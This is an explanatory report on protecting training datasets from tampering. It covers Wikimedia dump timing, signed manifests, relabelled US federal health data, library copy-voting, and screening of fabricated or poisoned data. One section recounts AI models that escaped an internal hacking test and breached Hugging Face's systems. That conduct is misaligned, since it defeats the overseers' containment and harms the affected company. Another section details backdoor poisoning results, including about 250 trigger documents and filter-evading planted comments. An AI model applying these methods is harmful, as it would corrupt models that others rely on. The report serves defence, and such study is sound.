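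The original 6.5% is a minimum based on imperfect timing, so the larger remaining 10.5% does not show that random order makes matters worse. An attacker who knew the exact minute could succeed almost every time against a fixed order, but could not know it if the order were random. The 89.5% is probably somewhat optimistic, however. According to the same paper, about 10% of bad edits last more than a day, and an edit that lasts through the whole snapshot is included regardless of the order.

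The other defence is a review delay. Wikimedia would make a first copy, hold it for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in that time before releasing it. It would have to ignore later edits by everyone else, or an attacker could use the delay to delete good material. Lengthening the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits removed from 50% to 90%.

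A delay is the better choice for a file released monthly, because losing one day hardly matters. Neither defence works well for articles that few people watch, or for false statements that look plausible to editors.

The river archive has a similar weakness. If an intruder changes an old peak reading at 23:55 and restores it at 00:10, the midnight release will include the false figure with a valid signature. The agency cannot delay new readings, because forecasters need them at once, but it can hold each change to an older file for a day while a hydrologist reviews it.

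### How Wikimedia produces its exports now

Wikimedia has since built a new export system. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a decision on 12 January 2026 to publish the new files beside the old ones and to stop the mid-month run. On its *Wikimedia Downloads* page, the Wikimedia Foundation now recommends the new files and marks the old text dumps as deprecated. However, the engineers have no plan to remove the old system's articles-only file, which many developers use to prepare training text.

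Wikimedia builds the new exports from a large internal table of copied edits instead of from the live wiki. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, it updates the table every hour and checks it against the wiki daily. On the 1st of the month, a program turns the table into files. In a test run described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* (2025), the full history of English Wikipedia took about 26 hours, while 855 smaller wikis took 11.5 hours in total.

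The 2023 estimate therefore does not describe the new files, though it may still be roughly right for the articles-only file. The engineers' plans for the new system don't include a random order or a review delay. If the program reads the table as it stood at one moment, an attacker no longer has to predict a separate time for each article. Monthly publication gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but a bad edit that gets through stays in the newest file for longer.

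Developers can add their own delay by using the full history. For each article, they would take the newest version that stood for at least 24 hours before the export. An edit made ten minutes before the export would fail this test, so the program would use the previous version. The articles-only file doesn't allow this because it has no earlier versions.

Each new wiki export comes with a list of SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). The software writes this list only after the wiki's export has succeeded, so its presence also indicates that the files are complete. The plan does not mention signing the list. Even a signed list would not reveal vandalism already in the exported files, because the hashes would cover that text too.

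Hosts should also compare every export with the previous one before publishing it. In September 2025, a user on Wikimedia Phabricator noticed that one English Wikipedia file was 74.9 gigabytes instead of the usual 25 or so, and suspected that 99% of users would not notice. A program that flags any file whose size has changed by more than 10% would have caught the difference.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

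A dataset can include code, such as a script that tells other software how to read the files. If the host runs the script, for example to build a preview, the uploader's code runs on the host's computers. Permission to upload a dataset is therefore more dangerous than it appears, and anyone can get it on a public platform.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports an intrusion that began when a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. From there, the intruder obtained credentials and reached several internal systems over a weekend. The company had established that an autonomous AI agent carried out the attack, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped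 from an internal test of their hacking ability.

Hugging Face closed the routes that had let the dataset run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. Other hosts should assume that uploaded code is hostile. The safest policy is to accept only formats that cannot contain code. A host that needs to run scripts should use an isolated machine with no credentials or network connection, and erase it afterwards.

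### "No evidence of tampering" and proof

In its disclosure, Hugging Face says it found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications, but it describes its own software packages more firmly, as "verified clean". The difference is easy to miss. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* states flatly that nobody had tampered with the public datasets.

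The company based its finding on an investigation that included a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Such an investigation can miss a change if the logs do not cover every system or the intruder altered them. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls conclusions like the company's "bounded findings" because the absence of a record does not prove that nothing happened.

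A signed manifest provides evidence that does not depend on the host's logs. If a publisher had signed one before that weekend with a key kept off the platform, anyone could have checked the files against it afterwards, whatever the intruder could reach.

The finding is still good evidence. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later reported that the only customer content accessed was solutions to hacking tests in five datasets, so the intruder seems to have wanted something other than altered data. Manifests could not have shown what the intruder read, because reading a file does not change its hash. A host needs good logs to find that out.

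Most publishers will not sign manifests in the near future, so the host could instead list the current hash of every public dataset each night, sign the list on a machine that the main systems cannot control, and publish it. After an intrusion, staff would compare all the datasets with the last list from before it began, and would have to ask publishers only about the datasets that had changed since.

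### Backups and restoration

A copy that updates automatically is a poor backup, because it soon picks up any damage to the original. The agency needs backups that no account on the live archive can change or delete. Some storage services can prevent anyone, including the customer's own administrators, from changing or deleting a file until a set date. A disk in a locked cupboard also works.

The agency should keep backups for longer than an intruder might go unnoticed. If somebody alters a file on day 940 and the agency finds out on day 1,000, a backup system that keeps only the last thirty days will have no clean copy of the file. Each backup takes up 3 gigabytes, so the agency can keep one from every month permanently. A few times a year, it should also practise restoring a backup on a separate machine and check the result against the signed manifest from the backup's date.

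After an intrusion, the agency can restore the archive as follows:

1. Stop all changes and put a warning on the download page.
2. Copy the logs and the affected disks before repairing anything.
3. Close the route the intruder used, rebuild the machines and replace every credential they held.
4. Find the last signed manifest from before the intrusion and compare every file with it.
5. Restore the files that differ, then reapply the later changes that the agency can confirm were genuine.
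6. Sign a new release and publish a list of the files affected, with the hashes of the false versions and the dates they were online.

If staff restore the files while an intruder still has a working credential, the intruder can change them again. Copying the disks early matters because rebuilding a machine destroys evidence of what happened on it.

The genuine changes in step 5 may take the longest to check. If the intrusion lasted from day 940 to day 1,000, the agency has to check about 60,000 new files from that period against raw gauge readings. It should mark any it cannot confirm instead of deleting them, since a gap in the record could hide a flood just as a false reading could.

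The forecasting team can use the list from step 6 to search its training data for the false files' hashes, and the chatbot's operator can use it to work out which answers relied on those files. The agency should also keep the false files in a restricted folder so that investigators can see what people were told.

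## Independent copies and the detection of unannounced changes

If the water agency lowers one of its old recorded peaks without announcing it, the new release still passes every signature and log check. Only an outsider who kept the earlier file or its hash can detect the change.

### Relabelled health data

On 5 March 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs changed a dataset on veterans' use of health care in 2021. It renamed a column from "gender" to "sex" and made the same change in the dataset's title and description. The department had not modified the dataset since publishing it in 2022. In *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, published in The Lancet, Freilich and Kesselheim (2025) found that the dataset's change log was still empty on 1 May.

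The two researchers looked for similar edits at that department, at the Department of Health and Human Services and at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 20 January and 25 March. The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* describes their method. They compared older versions from the Internet Archive, a charity that saves copies of web pages, with the current ones by hand, using the comparison tool in Microsoft Word. They looked for changed words and ignored numbers.

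Mather (2025), in *July 3 Article in the Lancet*, quotes results from a comparison of 232 datasets with their archived versions. Of these, 114 (49%) were substantially different. In 106 of the 114, an agency had replaced "gender" with "sex". Agencies logged or otherwise indicated the change in only 15 of the 114. In 89 datasets, the edits affected how the data was classified, for example through a column header, and in the other 25 they affected descriptive text. A few edits were unrelated to gender, such as the replacement of "social determinants of health" with "non medical factors" in four datasets.

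The 49% applies only to the study's sample, not to federal data in general. Euronews (2025) describes the 232 datasets as ones that agencies edited between late January and late March, which would leave out all unedited datasets. The researchers also needed an archived version of each dataset for comparison, and many had none, so they caution that their sample may not be representative. The study is stronger evidence of undisclosed changes, because it found 99 datasets with substantial edits and no notice, and that finding doesn't depend on a representative sample. It can't show whether agencies altered any numbers, because its method would have missed such changes.

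Freilich and Kesselheim found no statement from the agencies confirming or explaining the changes. They suggest the agencies may have been complying with a presidential directive to remove messages that promote "gender ideology". The timing fits, since the directive dates from 20 January and The Journalist's Resource reports that 4% of the changes came in late January and 72% in March. The daily rate was roughly nine times higher in March than in late January.

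Changing "gender" to "sex" improved a quarter of the altered datasets by making their wording consistent, since the agency had already used "sex" elsewhere for the same data. But if a survey asked about gender and its column now says "sex", a developer who merges it with hospital records of patients' sex would treat the answers to two different questions as one variable. Most people would answer both questions the same way, so the overall accuracy of a model trained on the merged data would barely change, and the resulting errors would fall mainly on people whose answers differ. A program that looks for a column called "gender" could also fail to find it and continue without that data.

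### Counting what has gone

Agencies also removed whole datasets. Freilich, Price and Kesselheim (2025) report in *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government* that the CDC removed 203 datasets between 21 January and 11 February 2025, reducing its online total by 13%, from 1,519 to 1,316.

Comparing dataset totals from two dates can miss a dataset that disappears and returns between them. A dataset of county figures on heart disease deaths was unavailable from 31 January to 10 February and came back with "gender" changed to "sex". The Social Vulnerability Index, which planners use to predict which communities a natural disaster would hit hardest, returned only after a court order on 11 February.

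The number of datasets listed on Data.gov is a poor guide to how many have been removed. News reports often say that the government removed 3,000 datasets. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* traces that figure to a fall in the catalogue's counter in the new administration's first weeks. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab later saw the catalogue grow by 6,000 entries in one month and shrink by 2,000 the next. Such swings happen whenever agencies reorganise their websites.

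The monitoring group dataindex.us counts more strictly. It includes a data product if an agency has stopped collecting the data, has stopped publishing a calculated product that outsiders could not easily replace, or has removed substantive elements from a product that continues. Each case needs primary evidence, such as an agency notice. A product with fifty state pages counts once. The group tracks data that agencies took down and later restored, but leaves it out of the total.

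The group counted 28 terminated data products by this method in July 2026. On 5 October, dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker* had 375 entries, of which 38 were terminated datasets. The tracker also covers tools and removed data elements, such as a dropped survey question. The group finds some terminations late, and in August it added one that dated from February. The rise from 28 to 38 therefore does not mean that agencies ended ten datasets in three months.

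Agencies end data collections under every administration, so someone has to judge which endings are unusual. The Department of Agriculture stopped its survey of mink farms in August 2025, saying it was no longer necessary. The industry had been shrinking for years, but the tracker's makers thought the survey was worth keeping because COVID had spread between animals and people on mink farms.

The tracker has no category for columns that an agency has only relabelled, so it provides no current figure to compare with the Lancet study's 114. The extent of unannounced relabelling since March 2025 is therefore unknown.

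### Monitoring a source

A consumer who depends on a dataset can watch it without the publisher's help:

1. Capture the files, their documentation and the catalogue entry on a fixed schedule, and save the time and the server's response with them.
2. Hash everything and list the files that are new, missing or different since the last capture.
3. For each file that differs, compare the values, the column names and the documentation separately.
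4. Look for an explanation, and mark each change as a correction, a routine update or unexplained.

The capture schedule determines which temporary changes the consumer can see. If captures are c days apart, an edit that lasts d days (with d less than c) has a d/c chance of appearing in a capture. Daily captures would catch a two-hour edit one time in twelve. An edit that stays in place will appear in the next capture, so a weekly schedule is enough for a dataset that changes once a year.

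Hashes show which files need attention but not why, and even reordering columns changes a file's hash. Library Innovation Lab's *Why binoc exists* introduces Binoc, a free program that reads common formats and reports differences in terms of rows and columns. In an example from the Lab, Binoc lists a reordered table under clerical changes and a changed database under substantive ones. Without an extra component, however, Binoc can't read the database. It reports only that the content changed and gives its size as 12.0 KB both before and after.

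Binoc separates the description of a change from its importance, which the user sets. This is the right design because importance depends on how the data is used. Reordered columns do not harm a training program that finds each column by name, but a program that expects the water level in the third column could train on the wrong numbers.

Step 3 needs to compare values, words and documentation because a change can show up in only one of them. Comparing values would miss the change to the veterans' dataset, and comparing words would miss a lowered river peak. An agency can also redefine a column in the documentation without changing the column's name.

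Monitors can mistake a restructured dataset for one with deleted data. An analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists originally listed a "System Name" column as missing from the government's inventory of its AI systems. The organisation published a correction because the agency had restructured the dataset and the column was still there. Monitors should search the new version for the old values before they announce a deletion.

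Some datasets end without any file changing. The US Energy Information Administration last published its report on petroleum storage capacity in May 2024. It scheduled the next edition for 30 May 2025, postponed it to 30 June and then to summer 2026, and in February 2026 replaced the date on its website with "Discontinued". Hash checks on the existing files would have passed throughout, so a monitor needs to track when the next release is due and raise an alert when it is late.

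Harvard's Library Innovation Lab and dataindex.us are also building software to monitor outside signs of change, such as news reports and amendments to the US Code. *An Automated Data Monitoring Toolkit and the AI Benchmarking Exercise* (Library Innovation Lab, 2026) describes a trial in which ten information professionals assessed the risk to federal datasets and then compared their conclusions with ChatGPT's. The lab gives no accuracy figures, so it is too early to leave such assessments to a chatbot.

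### One comparison for the river archive

Suppose the university captures the river archive every night and compares release 950 with release 949.

| Difference | Files | Explanation found | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| New files for day 950 | 1,000 | The agency adds them every night | Routine update |
| Gauge 417's peak on day 600 goes from 2.40 to 4.20 | 1 | Change log, supported by the raw file | Correction |
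| Gauge 52's column "height above mark" becomes "depth", with the same values | 30 | None | Unexplained |
| Ninety days of files from gauge 88 are missing | 90 | None | Unexplained |
| The datasheet no longer mentions the weir at gauge 417 | 1 | None | Unexplained |

The old manifest lists 949,000 data files and the new one lists 949,910. Someone who checked only the total would see an increase of 910 and suspect nothing. The university compares the two manifests line by line and finds that 948,879 data files are unchanged, so it has to open only the 31 that differ and the datasheet.

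The agency wrote the log entry for gauge 417 itself, so the entry alone does not show that the change was a correction. The university captured the raw file long before the edit, and that file confirms the peak of 4.20.

The edit to gauge 52 in the river archive resembles the relabelling of the health data. A gauge measures the water's height above a fixed mark, which may not be level with the riverbed. If the mark at gauge 52 is 0.6 metres above the bed, a reading of 4.20 means that the river is 4.80 metres deep. The new heading would then wrongly label 4.20 as the depth, and a model that estimates flow from depth would underestimate the flow. The agency may have had a good reason for the edit, such as a survey showing that the mark is level with the bed.

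The university should send the agency the old and new hashes and ask for an explanation. Until it gets an answer, the forecasting team can keep using the release 949 versions of the 120 affected data files and the old datasheet. If the agency replies that a blocked pipe had spoiled gauge 88's readings, the university should treat the deletion as a correction and publish the reply beside it. If nobody answers within, say, a month, the university should publish both versions and describe the change as unexplained, without accusing the agency of wrongdoing.

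### Harvard's copies of federal data

An old copy is useful only if somebody made it before the data changed. The Bureau of Prisons stopped reporting inmates' gender identity overnight, in a report that nobody had archived. The Federation of American Scientists notes that outsiders can't reconstruct how the bureau reclassified the data.

Harvard's Public Data Project began copying data before most of the 2025 changes. It released its Data.gov archive to the public on 6 February 2025 (Library Innovation Lab, *Announcing Data.gov Archive*, 2025). The 311,000-dataset collection is 17.9 terabytes (Library Innovation Lab, *Data.gov Archive Search*). The project has since also copied the Smithsonian's public-domain data.

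The Library Innovation Lab packages each dataset with its hashes, its Data.gov description and the messages that the lab's computer exchanged with the server during the download, then signs and timestamps the package. According to the lab's *bag-nabit*, the instructions for the packaging software, the signature means that whoever controlled a particular email address or web domain vouched for the contents at or before the stated time. The signature relies on ordinary domain and email certificates, so people can still check it if the archive's website closes.

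This proves that Harvard had these bytes by that date. We have only Harvard's word that they came from the agency, because the agency did not sign them and a secure web connection leaves no proof that a third party could check later. The saved server messages help an investigator, but they come from the lab's own computer. Harvard has no obvious motive to forge a table of vegetable prices, so its word is good evidence for most purposes. For data that may end up in court, a matching hash from a second library that downloaded the data itself would be better.

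The copies have gaps, mostly because Data.gov is a catalogue. Some entries link directly to a file, and others link to a web page where a person can find it. Library Innovation Lab's "shallow crawl" saves only the directly linked files. If the river agency's entry led to a download page, the crawl would miss the million files behind it. A researcher should therefore check that a package contains the data before counting the dataset as saved.

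The same distinction matters when an entry disappears from the catalogue. 404 Media's *Archivists Work to Identify and Save the Thousands of Datasets Disappearing* describes two National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration datasets that were no longer on Data.gov. One, of water temperatures from Hawaiian coral reefs, was still on one of the agency's websites. The other, of seabed surveys from the Flower Garden Banks, seemed to be gone from the internet.

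Harvard numbers its versions by download, so v2 is the copy from the second time the lab fetched a dataset. A user can detect a change only by comparing two archived versions or, if the archive has just one, by comparing it with the agency's current file.

### Repairing copies by comparison

Anyone who keeps a copy for decades has to protect it from disk failures and accidental deletions by administrators. LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), software from Stanford University Libraries, lets a group of libraries find and repair such damage by comparing their copies.

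CLOCKSS, an archive of scholarly publications that uses the software, explains the procedure. A library's server regularly picks one of its collections at random and calls a poll on it. It invites a random sample of the other servers to vote and sends each a new random number. Every voter generates a second random number and computes, for each file in its own copy:

```
vote = H(poller's number || voter's number || file contents)
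```

The poller runs the same calculation on its own files and compares the results. If it has a file that doesn't match the consensus, or lacks one that the others have, it requests a copy from a server that agreed with the consensus. It checks the replacement before accepting it.

The random numbers stop a server from voting with a hash it saved years ago. Every vote requires a new calculation from the stored file, so a server that has lost or damaged the file cannot produce the correct hash.

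Around 2014, CLOCKSS had 12 servers. Each called a poll on a given collection about every 100 days, so one server or another was checking its copy about every eight days. But each poll checked only the copy on the server that called it, so damage to one copy could last about 100 days. In a sample of more than 40,000 polls, the great majority ended in complete agreement. CLOCKSS attributes most of the rest to servers that were still collecting the files.

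A LOCKSS network has no master list of hashes. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* argues that whoever corrupts such a list can undermine every copy at once. This objection is weaker for a signed manifest if many people hold it and an attacker can't forge the signature. A signed manifest can identify one good copy among ten bad ones, which a vote among the copies cannot do. But voting works for the many datasets that no publisher signed, and it still works after keys have been lost or broken. Libraries that hold the river archive should use both signed manifests and voting.

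Voting among copies can destroy evidence when the publisher changed the data. Suppose five libraries copy the file for gauge 417, one before the agency secretly lowers the recorded peak and four afterwards. The altered copies would outvote the original, and an automatic repair could overwrite the only evidence of the edit. LOCKSS repairs automatically only when the consensus is overwhelming, so that people have time to investigate, but four to one might well qualify. The libraries should treat each release as a separate item and hold votes only among copies of the same release.

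### When copies disagree

Suppose a journalist finds a peak of 4.20 metres in the university's copy and 2.40 on the agency's website. The journalist first needs to check whether the two files are from the same release. If they are, one of them is damaged or forged, and the signed manifest will show which. If they come from different releases, both may be what the agency published at the time, and the journalist needs to find out when and why the figure changed, since the older file is not necessarily the better one.

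Which copy is authoritative depends on the question. The agency decides which figure is official today, but it has no special authority over what it published last year, and a library's signed and timestamped copy is better evidence of that. If the figure is the height a river reached, neither the agency nor the library can settle the actual height by declaration.

US law protects the public copy of an agency's data less than many users assume. Agencies must preserve the official record of their data for a set period, and they class only 1% to 3% of records as permanent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov* (2026), files on a website may count as convenience copies, which an agency can take down as long as it keeps the record copy. The OPEN Government Data Act does not require agencies to keep data online.

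Agencies often don't have to announce changes to their data. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, they must invite public comment before making substantive changes to a survey or form, but usually not before ending one. Data from satellites and from sensors such as river gauges typically has no notice requirement. The Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions* concludes that most of the recent cuts were probably legal under the act. Consumers therefore have to monitor the data for changes themselves.

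Independent copies, however, go stale. A university that copied the river archive on day 940 and never returned would still list the peak for gauge 417 as 2.40 after the agency corrected it to 4.20 in release 950. A user who chose the university's copy because they distrusted the agency would get the wrong peak, even though the file was intact. Official versions can go stale too. The CDC's Social Vulnerability Index came back online by court order, but the CDC no longer updates it.

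Anyone who publishes a copy should state on it the date they captured it, the date they last compared it with the source and, if the source has gone, the date it disappeared. If the last comparison found a difference, the page should link to both versions and to any explanation from the source's publisher. A forecaster can then use the corrected value while an investigator looks up the old one.

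## Screening data that is intact but false or malicious

Every library's copy of the river archive can match the agency's signed manifest and still give the wrong height for a flood. Software computes a hash from a file's bytes and a signature from the hash, so neither can reveal a wrong measurement. If a faulty sensor reports 2.40 metres when the water stands at 4.20, the agency hashes and signs 2.40. If a university corrected the figure in its own copy, that copy would fail the integrity check.

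### Health datasets of doubtful origin

*Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026, Journal of Medical Internet Research) discusses a set of photographs that researchers used to train programs to recognise autism from children's faces. The details come from The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*. In 2019 a retired engineer collected more than 2,900 photographs from websites, labelled half of the children autistic and half not, and uploaded the set to Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for sharing data. Nobody had confirmed any of the diagnoses. At least 90 publications cited some version of the dataset. Springer Nature found 38 among its own publications, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* reported in March 2026 that the publisher had retracted all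 of them.

In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in two popular Kaggle datasets of patient records on stroke and diabetes. They checked the datasets against the nine items on data origin in TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for clinical models that estimate a patient's risk of a disease. Neither dataset met any of the nine, according to the lead author's university, QUT (2026). The uploaders had not recorded when, where, why or how the data was collected.

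The contents looked wrong too. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the two datasets had thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values, whereas real patient records usually have many gaps. An early version of the study, quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026), called the datasets "likely to be simulated or fabricated". The published abstract says only that nobody could verify their authenticity, which is enough to rule out using them in patient care.

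Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that had built prediction models from the two datasets. There was evidence that three of the models had been used clinically, a medical device patent cited another, and 86 review articles cited models from these studies. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, developers had turned 11 more into computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online. About 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations.

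Several papers named a source for the stroke data, but they named different ones, including clinics in Bangladesh and a consulting firm's health records. When critics challenged one paper, an author replied by citing 25 others that had used the same data.

Journals have acted slowly. QUT had counted seven retractions by July 2026, and Springer Nature, Elsevier and MDPI were investigating more papers when Retraction Watch contacted them in the spring. Kaggle declined to remove the two datasets because they did not break its terms of service. It told Retraction Watch that it relies on uploaders to describe where data came from, and that synthetic data is legitimate for testing software. Testing software is a legitimate use, but users can only treat data as synthetic if someone has labelled it as such.

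Kaggle did remove a third dataset, a collection of faces that supposedly showed people who had had a stroke. Many had Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping, and others were film stars. The statistician Adrian Barnett, one of Gibson's co-authors, told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle left it up. He then traced four of the pictures to a Canadian dental journal, whose copyright complaint led Kaggle to remove the dataset (Retraction Watch, *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, 2026). The table of stroke patients was still online in late July.

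Nobody knows how common such datasets are. *Copycats* (2024) described duplicated data, missing licences and missing metadata among medical images on open platforms. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets.

### How little bad data can matter

In the health datasets, all the data was suspect, but a large training collection may contain only a few bad documents among billions of good ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether so few bad documents could still affect a model. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest was trained on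 over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish. The team measured it by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

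The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. It also held when the team fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

The figure of 250 is not a universal threshold, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and the largest model was small by current standards. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not measure how many a filter would have removed. They also did not give the models trained from scratch the safety training that a commercial model receives. When they trained some of the language-switching models further on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

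False medical statements can do harm without a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a Nature Medicine study by Alber and colleagues, simulated an attack that replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, while scores on standard tests did not change. The increase is modest and came from prompts designed to provoke bad answers. The unchanged scores are more worrying, because a developer who relied on them would have released the model.

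The harm from false data may also depend on its subject. Supplementary figures to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* show that names of specific medicines are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, a public collection of training text. A false claim about a rarely mentioned drug is probably offset by fewer true statements.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added invented reader comments to saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the filters for an open training collection. About 5.5% of these pages passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filters screen for poor writing and the wrong language, so they treated planted comments much like genuine ones.

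Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, it shifted their largest model's preferences by 19 percentage points, but the shift fell to 2.6 points after clean fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a planted behaviour survived clean fine-tuning, and more strongly in larger models, though most of their runs used far more than 250 documents. The results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning examples never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to remove the behaviour. Until somebody tests this explanation, developers should not count on later training to undo the effects of earlier data.

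### Why a small percentage is not a safety argument

A developer might call a training set safe because at most 0.001% of it is malicious. The table applies that limit to the four model sizes in Souly and colleagues' experiment, where poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents allowed by a 0.001% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
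| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

For the smallest model, the limit allows fewer documents than the 100 that failed, but for the largest it allows six times the number that succeeded. A fixed percentage therefore becomes less safe as the dataset grows, and a larger dataset usually also gives outsiders more places to insert something.

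A sound argument therefore needs an estimate of how many malicious documents could get in. Filters help by raising the number an attacker must submit. If a filter catches 90% of them, the attacker must submit about 2,500 to get 250 through. That is difficult where an editor has to approve each one, but trivial where a program can post freely.

Random inspection works as poorly here as it does for finding a few altered files. A team that read 10,000 of 260 million documents would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250.

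The percentage of corrupted data is still the right measure of general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, randomly corrupted part of the training text and found that models' prediction loss on clean text grew smoothly with the corrupted share. A disk fault that scrambles one file in a million is therefore a much smaller problem than 250 documents written as an attack. The count of 250 does not carry over to the river agency's flood model, because the experiments behind it covered only language models.

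### Plausibility and unit checks

Most of the files that any screen flags will usually be good. Suppose one of the agency's 1,000 daily files is wrong, and a screen catches 90% of wrong files but also flags 1% of good ones. The screen will raise about eleven false alarms for each error it finds. The agency should therefore hold flagged files for review instead of deleting them.

The simplest screen compares each value with what is physically possible. A river's level cannot be lower than its bed, and a broad lowland river cannot rise three metres in 15 minutes. A patient cannot be 190 years old. Such rules catch typing errors, broken sensors and some mistakes with units. If the script that converts feet to metres failed on the day of the flood, the file would give the peak as 13.78 metres, which is higher than the bridge, instead of 4.20 metres.

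A missed conversion from feet to metres is harder to spot on an ordinary day. A level of 1.20 metres is 3.94 feet, and 3.94 metres is a believable flood level. The agency can catch the error by comparing each gauge's average before and after every software change, because a missed conversion multiplies all the readings by 3.28. Converting twice divides them by 3.28, which makes a flood look like a normal water level.

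Limits that are too tight cause false alarms. If the agency uses the highest level ever recorded as its upper limit, it will reject accurate readings from the next record flood. An adversary can evade the check just by keeping false values within the limits, as the intruder does by changing 4.20 to 2.40.

### Duplicates and outliers

Duplicate detection finds records that appear more often than they should. Hashes find exact copies, and perceptual hashes find near copies of pictures. This screen would have flagged the stroke and diabetes tables before anyone trained a model on them. In the river archive, it finds a stuck sensor that sends the same reading 96 times a day.

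Genuine data can contain duplicates. A frozen river can give 96 identical readings, and two real patients can share an age, a weight and a smoking habit if the table records little else. An adversary can also avoid a screen for duplicates by making every document different. Graf and colleagues included a filter that removes duplicate documents, and it did not change how many planted comments survived.

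Outlier detection flags values far from the rest. It is good at finding a single spike or a misplaced decimal point, and bad at telling an error from a rare event. Suppose the forecasting team deletes any daily peak more than three standard deviations above the gauge's average:

```
average daily peak, gauge 417       1.20 m
standard deviation                  0.45 m
limit = 1.20 + 3 × 0.45          =  2.55 m

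true flood peak on day 600          4.20 m    deleted
same peak with digits swapped       2.40 m    kept
```

The filter deletes the true reading, though it would have kept the false one. It can also do a lot of damage by deleting only a few readings. If the river rose above 2.55 metres on nine of the 1,000 days, all during three floods, the filter removes less than 1% of the gauge's record, but that includes the peak of every flood. If water reaches the street at 3.50 metres, the flood model gets no readings near that level.

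The team may not notice. If it filters the test data the same way, the model's measured error will probably fall, because floods are the hardest days to predict.

A better filter checks how the readings change over the day. A faulty sensor's reading often jumps from 1.20 to 4.20 and back within 15 minutes, whereas a flood on this river rises for hours and recedes over days. This filter still fails if someone invents a smooth flood or flattens a real one into a modest rise. The team should also keep the flagged file, with a note of the rule that flagged it, so that a hydrologist can restore it.

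Halder and colleagues work out the underlying trade-off for a simplified statistical model in which extreme values are rare but informative. Their filter caps large values instead of deleting them. With a cap of τ, the distortion in the result is roughly:

```
distortion ≈ a · τ^-(q-1)  +  b · ε · τ
```

Here ε is the share of poisoned examples, q measures how quickly values become rarer as they get more extreme, and a and b are constants. The first term is the loss from trimming genuine extremes, and the second is the influence of poisoned examples, which grows with the cap. The cap that balances the two is proportional to ε^(-1/q). If q is 2, a hundredfold drop in the poisoned share raises the best cap tenfold.

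The agency can therefore use a looser filter, and keep more of its real flood readings, if it controls who can write to the archive. A consumer who scrapes readings from unknown websites needs a tighter filter, which will discard some readings of real floods.

### Comparison with an independent source

Outside evidence, such as rainfall records or a photograph of the river, is useful only if the same fault could not have affected it. Comparing the data with such evidence catches errors that look ordinary inside the file, including the swapped digits. The reverse image search that exposed the stroke photographs was one such comparison.

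Alber and colleagues built an automatic version for medicine. Their program compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical terms. It caught 91.9% of harmful statements. Its F1 score of 85.7%, which combines that figure with the share of flags that were correct, implies that about one flag in five was false. The program screens a model's answers, but a developer could screen training text the same way.

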